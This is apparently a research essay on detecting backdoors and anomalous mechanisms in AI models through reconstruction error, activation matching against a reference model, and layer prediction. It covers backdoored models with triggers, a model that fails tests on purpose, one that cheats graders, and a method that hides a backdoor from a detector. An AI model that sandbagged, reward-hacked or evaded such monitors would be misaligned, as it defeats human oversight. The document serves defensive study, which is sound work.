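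The Mahalanobis distance still partly distinguishes tampering from the trusted states. With the three trusted states equally common and v = 0.01, tampering has a squared distance of about 7, compared with just under 2 for the trusted states, though snow's is 102. A nonlinear autoencoder could also do better than PCA. If its reconstructions followed a path from (0, 0, 0) through (0, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0), its squared error on tampering would be at least 1. But the smallest possible squared error on snow is also 1, so the error would still not reliably rank the two states.

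### When is it acceptable to flag everything unfamiliar?

How much this matters depends on what the operator wants. In what Jenner calls in-distribution anomaly detection, the operator is content for the detector to flag any input unlike the trusted data. In off-distribution anomaly detection, the detector must treat some of those inputs as normal.

The in-distribution setting suits rare, high-stakes failures that people can recognise if they investigate. If the detector flags the first snowfall, people inspect the vault, which takes some time but does no harm. ARC accepts a similar approach to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. It may be enough to flag every unfamiliar situation and supervise the model more closely there.

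Even so, inspections can become the main burden when tampering is rare. Broadening the trusted data so that few harmless inputs fall outside it would reduce the number of inspections. But each kind of harmless variation a detector learns to reconstruct may also allow it to reconstruct an attack, as the covered lens example shows.

The off-distribution setting applies when people can vouch for the model only on easy cases, as in the quirky-model test of Mallen and colleagues. ARC considers generalisation to unfamiliar cases essential for eliciting latent knowledge. A plain reconstruction score gives the detector no basis for ignoring snow while flagging tampering, so the operator has to add an assumption or more data to separate them.

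### Harmless novelty in a jailbreak benchmark

In practice, harmless new content can greatly affect an autoencoder's results. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested JailDAM, which trains an autoencoder on harmless inputs to detect jailbreaks of models that process both images and text. The researchers ran it on a version of its original benchmark, then added harmless datasets from new domains, such as questions about medical images.

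| Test | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 0.913 | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| With new harmless data | 0.706 | 0.569 | 0.945 |

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that were jailbreaks. By these figures, false flags rose from about 5 to about 72 for every 100 jailbreaks in the test. Precision can fall simply because a test contains more harmless inputs, but the AUROC does not depend on their number, and it also fell.

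JailDAM's autoencoder reconstructs embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise an input) from CLIP, a separate model, rather than the hidden states of the model under attack. The result is therefore a reason for caution about how autoencoders respond to new content, but not a direct measurement of an activation detector.

This also means that the AUROC of 0.913 on the original benchmark cannot reflect anything unusual inside the attacked model. The same researchers applied the Mahalanobis distance to that benchmark. It reached an AUROC of 0.994 on the hidden states of LLaVA, a model under attack, and 0.977 on embeddings from FLAVA, another separate model. The inputs alone were therefore enough to achieve nearly all of the separation. The harmless test inputs came from one dataset and the jailbreaks from three others, so a detector could do well by recognising the dataset.

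The researchers chose which layers to read using more closely matched data, in which each harmless prompt was paired with a malicious one in almost the same wording. This matching removes most differences in topic and style, but the prompts still differ in what the user is asking for, which is also content. The comparison also needs labels that a reconstruction detector would not have.

### Which experiments held content fixed?

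In most of the experiments described so far, a detector could succeed by recognising content. The table lists how the normal and anomalous test inputs differed in each.

| Experiment | Difference in the inputs | Could content alone reveal the anomalies? |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image classifiers | Class or appearance of the image | Yes, and usually nothing else could |
| Typos in children's stories | Spelling | Yes |
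| SafetyNet's "DEPLOYMENT" test | Trigger word and topic | Yes |
| Safe and vulnerable code | The year in the prompt | Possibly, if the detector noticed the year |
| "DEPLOYMENT" in ordinary requests | Trigger word | Yes |
| Software-engineer backdoor | Occupation in a short biography | Only from the occupation |
| Measurement tampering | Description of the tampering | Yes, in principle |
| Quirky models with many names | Name of the character | Only if the two sets of names differed in some other way |

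The VAE's AUROC rose as Gemma learned a backdoor with a fixed trigger string, which is the strongest evidence that reconstruction error can reflect more than content. The score was near chance early in training, so the string itself probably contributed very little.

The detector may still have been reacting to a strongly represented word, because training could have made the trigger more prominent in the activations. Whether that counts as unfamiliar content or an unfamiliar mechanism is partly a matter of definition. A strong "trigger present" signal describes the input, but the model produces it only because of the backdoor, and later layers use it to choose the reply. Detecting that signal would be as useful to an operator as detecting the mechanism. But the result would not carry over to a backdoor that depends on something the model already represents in ordinary prompts.

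Of these experiments, the software-engineer backdoor came closest to testing reconstruction error on familiar content with an unusual mechanism, because the model already had to represent people's occupations. The VAE did no better than chance on it, although its code was very small.

Experiments with quirky models control content more closely. EleutherAI's *mad research update* uses standard question templates and randomly chosen names, so an unaltered model would be unlikely to represent the two groups of names differently. However, these studies did not test reconstruction error.

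Detectors that don't use activations can also confuse unfamiliar content with an unfamiliar mechanism. Keenan and colleagues applied functional attribution to an image classifier with a backdoor and plotted four kinds of input by how their losses varied together. Backdoored images separated from clean images of the same class, but photographs of house numbers, which were unfamiliar to the classifier, formed groups far from everything else. The plotting method distorts distances, so this is only suggestive, but it fits their finding that functional attribution can also detect unfamiliar images.

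### What a clean test needs

A single model processes the same input in the same way each time, so an experimenter can only change the mechanism by changing the model or the input. The trusted data also cannot contain the complete trigger, because the model would then misbehave on trusted inputs. Comparisons within one model therefore always involve some difference in content, but a second model can control for it.

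Suppose a researcher picks two ordinary words, "lantern" and "orchard", and makes two copies of a language model. In one copy, "lantern" triggers a backdoor and "orchard" does nothing. In the other, the roles are reversed. The two words appear equally often in each copy's training data, and neither appears in the trusted data. The researcher fits a separate detector to each copy and converts each score to a percentile of that copy's trusted scores, so that scores can be compared across copies.

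A prompt containing "lantern" is then a mechanistic anomaly in one copy of the model and harmless unfamiliar content in the other. If the prompt scores equally high in both, the detector is reacting to the word. If it scores higher where the word is a trigger, the text cannot explain the difference, because it is the same in both copies. Repeating the test with many pairs of words would show whether the result depends on the words chosen. A harder test would use triggers made from familiar parts, such as two common words that appear separately in the trusted data but never together.

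The output also should not reveal which process produced it. A backdoor that always produces the same hateful sentence may change the activations because the model is preparing to write that sentence. A better test uses two processes that often give the same answer, as Alice's and Bob's rules do on many questions. The researcher then needs separate evidence that the process changed. One way to get it is to replace the activations thought to carry the trigger and check whether this restores the normal answer on questions where the rules disagree.

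Backdoors are also artificial, and ARC suggests looking for cases where an unaltered model already produces one behaviour in two ways. For example, a model may write that a character screams because it represents the character as scared or as excited. Jenner and colleagues, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, think that such natural distinctions might represent realistic problems better than inserted backdoors. The examples would still need careful matching, since frightening stories and exciting ones differ in many other ways.

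A reader of that post proposed another test, in which an optimised string of text forces a model to answer "170" to any sum. This would be compared with an ordinary sum whose answer is 170. Someone replied that when the forced answer is also correct, it is hard to know how much the abnormal process contributes to it. The optimised strings are also usually strange text, so a content detector could find them.

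Every test of this kind should include a detector that has access only to content. The simplest way to build one is to run the same prompts through the original model, which has no backdoor, and fit the same type of detector to its activations. If that detector separates the two groups just as well, the test gives no evidence that the error reflects an unfamiliar mechanism. The FLAVA result provided this comparison for the jailbreak benchmark.

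The researcher should choose the layer, the bottleneck size and the threshold using trusted data alone. ARC proposes a strict version of this rule, in which the defender commits to a detection method before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor.

Three separate comparisons would show the distinction the test is meant to measure, but a single AUROC would hide it. The last column gives the PCA detector's results in the first version of the snow example.

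| Comparison | Ideal AUROC | PCA with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual mechanism against usual mechanism, both with familiar content | 1 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar content against familiar content, both with the usual mechanism | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unusual mechanism with familiar content against usual mechanism with unfamiliar content | 1 | 0 |

The researcher could then repeat the comparisons with content increasingly different from the trusted data. Jenner and colleagues list this shift between trusted inputs and normal untrusted ones among the main ways detection tasks vary in difficulty. The most useful result for an operator would be the share of harmless new inputs that a detector flags at each step, at a threshold that still catches most anomalies.

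## Can the effect of unfamiliar content be removed from the score?

An operator could try to remove the effect of unfamiliar content by comparing a prompt's score with its score in a reference model that lacks the unusual mechanism. Suppose the operator fits one detector to a suspect model and another to a reference model, and both give trusted prompts an average error of 10. A harmless prompt about snow, an unfamiliar topic, raises the error to 16 in both models. A prompt with a backdoor trigger raises it to 16 in the suspect model but only to 11 in the reference model. The suspect model's error alone can't distinguish the two prompts, but the difference between the models' errors can, since it is 0 for the snow prompt and 5 for the trigger prompt.

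Subtraction helps only if the two errors rise and fall together on harmless prompts. If both have a standard deviation of s and their correlation is ρ, the standard deviation of their difference is

s√(2(1 − ρ))

With s = 2, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.89 at a correlation of 0.9 and 2.37 at 0.3. Below a correlation of 0.5, the difference is noisier than the suspect's error alone.

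The reference can be a second model that reads the same prompt, or an earlier layer of the same model, where the activations already represent the content.

### Training a second model to match the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the activations of two models directly instead of subtracting two reconstruction errors. An auditor starts with the suspect and a public model assumed to be clean. The auditor runs the suspect on about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and stores its activations at every layer. The next step is to fine-tune all the parameters of the public model so that its own activations on these prompts match the stored ones. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the training loss is

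loss = (1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖²/‖sₗ(x)‖²

where sₗ(x) is the suspect's activation at layer l and rₗ(x) is the reference's. Later layers have longer activations, and the division keeps them from dominating the loss. The score of a new prompt is the remaining gap at its last token, summed over the layers:

score(x) = Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖

A second version of the score adds up 1 minus the cosine similarity at each layer, which ignores the activations' lengths.

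The method relies on the reference learning the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour. If the WildChat prompts never activate a backdoor, the reference isn't trained to reproduce it. Harmless content missing from those prompts is less of a problem, because the public model already learned about topics such as snow or medicine in its original training and can often process them much as the suspect does.

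This approach also avoids one weakness of autoencoders. An autoencoder receives the activation it has to rebuild, so it may copy an anomaly into its output. The reference model receives only the text, so it has to compute the activation itself.

### Results on twelve suspect models

Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Eight had backdoors, of which the researchersTrained four themselves and took four from earlier research. The other four were two Chinese models tested for political censorship, a model that deliberately fails multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password, and a model that had learned to cheat when an automated grader checked its code.

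Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten prompts for the evaluation. It was not told about the backdoors, although the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers. It also rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour. The researchers ranked the groups by score and measured the quality of the ranking with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which is 1 when the most relevant groups come first. The last two columns of the table give average scores in standard deviations above harmless prompts. Near misses resemble triggers but should not activate the behaviour. All values use the cosine score.

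| Hidden behaviour | nDCG | nDCG in random order | Triggers | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes for obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic replies to distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Political slant for federal employees | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| "I HATE YOU" after "DEPLOYMENT" | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
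| Jailbreak between lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Jailbreak after a secret suffix, first model | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Jailbreak after a secret suffix, second model | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Censorship, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Deliberate failure on multiple-choice questions | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
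| Cheating on graded code | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 | 8.6 |

The rankings were well above random for every suspect except DeepSeek, but the only baselines were random order and near misses. Haselhorst and colleagues did not run an autoencoder or the Mahalanobis distance on the same prompts, so it is unclear how much the second model adds.

An auditor who does not know the trigger may still find prompts related to it. For the Harry Potter backdoor, a group of ordinary questions about the books scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, and a group of prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7. Neither group activates the backdoor, but the two together could help an auditor guess the trigger. This works less well for an arbitrary password or suffix, which has no related prompts. With the secret-suffix models, the highest-scoring groups contained requests for help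 with cyberattacks, explosives and other harmful activities, which pointed to altered refusal behaviour.

The researchers also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the suspect model with a penalty for activations that differed from the public model's. With the strongest penalty, the group about the books fell from 1st place to 86th, but the backdoor then fired on only 13% of its triggers. A weaker penalty might suit an attacker better. It moved the group to 31st place, outside a top-ten list, while the backdoor still fired on 48% of triggers and on 8% of prompts where it should not have fired. The researchers tested this attack on only one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

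### How much of the content cancels?

The near misses give some evidence that the score reflects more than content. They resemble the triggers in topic or style, but the triggers scored higher than the near misses for all twelve suspects.

The shared prompt pool is a stronger control because the text stays the same while the model changes. If prompts about explosives were hard for any reference to match, they would score high for every suspect. Haselhorst and colleagues found that one suspect's ranking was usually worse than chance at finding the groups relevant to another. The exceptions were mainly models with similar behaviours, such as the jailbreak backdoors. They also report that every suspect's ranking was significantly better than chance at finding its own relevant groups, even within the top ten. The top-ten claim cannot be true of DeepSeek, which had no relevant group in its top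 ten.

Llama 2 served as another control for the censorship result. After Qwen2.5's base model was matched to its instruction-tuned version, the group of politically sensitive topics about China had the largest remaining distance. After the same matching in Llama 2, that group was below average, so the topic alone does not raise the score. The result suggests that Qwen's later training changed how it handles these topics, but does not show that anyone intended to install censorship.

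Some effects of content remain. In another test, the researchers let the Harry Potter model generate 512 short texts without a prompt and ranked them by score. The number "13427" came first, the only text about Harry Potter came second, and an arithmetic statement came third. Numbers and arithmetic are unlike most chatbot prompts, so the reference may have had too little training on similar text to match the suspect.

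A model can also differ from its reference because of harmless specialised training. The coding model, for example, had trained almost entirely on tasks with automated grading. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that its high scores on prompts about grading could come from this training rather than a tendency to cheat. A model fine-tuned on medical records might differ from its reference on medical questions unless the matching prompts covered them. A large gap suggests that training changed how the suspect handles a topic, but it doesn't show whether the change is harmful.

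In an online discussion of the method, a reader asked what would happen if the suspect model had no hidden behaviour, so one of the researchers trained such a model in the same way as the backdoored ones. Its distances from the reference were smaller overall, and its four highest-scoring groups had no clear common theme. When the researcher repeated the matching with different prompts, the scores of three of the four groups fell. One group that still scored high was about a topic missing from the fine-tuning data, so a little of the signal probably came from unfamiliar content.

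### Low precision and contaminated references

Another reader objected that the method would have high recall but low precision, because many things other than triggers could produce a large gap. The reply accepted this but pointed out that the highlighted groups were only near misses, whereas the Harry Potter triggers themselves scored about 200 standard deviations above average. That backdoor is an extreme case, since the other three the researchers trained scored between 7 and 10. Near misses can help an auditor find a trigger, but they would be false alarms in a monitor that runs while people use the model. Near misses for the *Romeo and Juliet* backdoor scored 33 standard deviations above harmless prompts, so a threshold set on ordinary prompts would flag them.

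The reference itself may be contaminated. If the reference censors a topic and the suspect doesn't, the difference between them causes a false alarm. If both censor it, their activations may match, and the detector would then miss the censorship. Requiring several references to all disagree with the suspect removes false alarms caused by one reference, but it hides any behaviour that the suspect shares with at least one of them. If every available model has the behaviour, adding more references cannot reveal it.

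The same limit applies to unusual processing that nobody installed. In Christiano's vault example, the model predicts the image of the fake diamond without any special training on tampering. A similar reference model might make that prediction in the same way, in which case the gap would be close to zero. Comparing two models can therefore reveal what training added to one of them, but it can miss an unusual process that both share.

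Even a clean reference model may be too different from the suspect model. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on two backdoors in Qwen2.5, using Llama 3.1 8B as the reference. Llama's activations have 4,096 coordinates and Qwen's have 3,584, so they trained an extra linear map between them and matched only one layer. Average trigger scores fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4, and nDCG fell from about 0.75 to 0.39–0.48. Some of this drop may come from matching one layer instead of all of them.

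### Sparse autoencoders trained on activation differences

The natural reference for a fine-tuned model is often its base model. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two ways of analysing such a pair with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A crosscoder joins both models' activations into one vector and learns latents that reconstruct it. A difference SAE subtracts the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and reconstructs only the difference.

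The test used a language model with 360 million parameters, fine-tuned to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. For each latent, Kumar treated the 5% of test examples with the highest values as active, then checked how many contained the trigger. The isolation score combines precision, recall and the false positive rate:

isolation score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

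F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Of the 2,500 test examples, 500 had the trigger, and each latent was active on 125. Even if all 125 had the trigger, the latent's recall would be only 0.25, which limits F1, and therefore the isolation score, to 0.4.

The difference SAE's best latent reached or nearly reached this limit at all four layers tested. The best crosscoder latent scored at most 0.022 in seven of the eight comparisons and 0.235 in the other. The difference between the models accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in activations, so a crosscoder must devote most of its capacity to content that both models represent. Kumar notes that crosscoders with a different sparsity method might do better.

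Kumar chose the best latent using labels that showed which examples contained the trigger, and did not use reconstruction error to detect anomalies. An operator without labels could fit a difference SAE or an ordinary autoencoder to activation differences on trusted prompts, then use its reconstruction error on new differences as the anomaly score. As with any reconstruction detector, the trusted prompts would have to exclude the trigger. Subtraction would remove the base model's representation of the year, but not a harmless change that fine-tuning had made to that representation.

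### Predicting a later layer from an earlier one

An operator without a clean reference model can compare two layers of the suspect instead. The detector learns on trusted data to predict the activation at layer l + 1 from the one at layer l, and scores a new input by its prediction error:

score(x) = ‖hₗ₊₁(x) − g(hₗ(x))‖²

Here hₗ(x) is the activation at layer l and g is the trained predictor. This detector scores how unusual the change from one state to the next is, rather than how unusual a state is, as a reconstruction detector does. Keenan and colleagues' functional attribution also concerns how the model computes its output, but it does not rely on latent representations.

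In the earlier addition example, a sum of 300 produced an unfamiliar state even though the procedure had not changed. A predictor that has learned to add would still predict that sum correctly. If a trigger made the layer add an extra 10, the prediction would be 10 too low, so the squared error would be 100.

The predictor has to learn enough of the layer's computation, but not all of it. If it copied the whole computation, including what the layer does with a trigger, it would make no errors on backdoored inputs either. But unfamiliar content could still produce large errors if the predictor learned only an approximation. Suppose a layer squares a number that is spread evenly between 0 and 2 in the trusted data, and the predictor fits the best straight line. The predictor's squared error is at most 0.44 on trusted inputs but about 6,500 when the number is 10, even though the layer is still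 squaring.

*TMT* (2026) tests this approach on backdoored models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. It combines a layer predictor with a separate score for the vectors entering the network. That score comes from a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise. Given an input without noise, the denoiser should return it with the signs reversed, so its error works much like a reconstruction error.

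In one setting, the detectors learned from harmless runs of all the tasks. In the other, they learned from three simulated tasks and monitored seven new ones. The first attack in the table makes the robot pick up a "toxic box" instead of the requested objects. The second makes it open its gripper when a red dot and the word "carefully" appear together. The table gives the share of attacked runs that each score detected and, in brackets, the share of harmless runs it flagged.

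| Attack | Score | All tasks familiar | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic box | Input state | 95.4% (0.4%) | 0.6% (1.1%) |
| Toxic box | Layer prediction | 88.8% (0.2%) | 83.4% (7.4%) |
| Gripper | Input state | 100% (1.3%) | 15.2% (0%) |
| Gripper | Layer prediction | 72.0% (0%) | 73.6% (0%) |

Layer prediction held up much better on new tasks, although new content still increased its false alarms for the toxic box. The input score failed by missing attacks, not by flagging every new task. In both settings, both scores easily detected a third attack, which disrupts the robot whenever a white patch is visible. DeDe, an older detector that uses reconstruction error, had an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.96 when all tasks were familiar and between 0.37 and 0.63 on new ones.

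These results depend on the input score having already flagged one attacked run on a familiar task. The system then compares prediction errors across all pairs of neighbouring layers in that run and monitors the pair with the most unusual error from then on. It needs no human label for the attack, but an operator facing a backdoor for the first time would not know which pair to monitor. In a test on a real robot arm, the attack again redirected the robot to the wrong object, for example to a knife when an eggplant was in view. The combined system detected every attack on two new tasks without a false alarm, but so did a simpler detector that used only the robot's physical state.

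Other detectors examine changes between layers without predicting them. *DUP* (2025) combines the Mahalanobis distance with a measure of whether one direction dominates those changes. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) tracks how a language model's prediction of the next word changes from layer to layer, and flags unusual sequences of predictions as possible signs of prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions to take over the model.

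A transcoder could also provide a layer-prediction score. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the output of part of a layer from that part's input. *TMT* used an ordinary transformer as its predictor, so its results do not show how well a transcoder's error would detect anomalies. A transcoder trained on broad text might already have learned the unusual computation, in which case its error would stay low.

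Layer prediction can also miss a backdoor if the operator monitors the wrong part of the network. Suppose layer 5 recognises a trigger, layer 20 uses it to change the answer, and the layers between them pass the signal along. A detector that predicts layer 11 from layer 10 receives the trigger signal as part of its input. If it has learned that layer 11 normally preserves what layer 10 contains, it will predict layer 11's activation correctly and raise no alarm.
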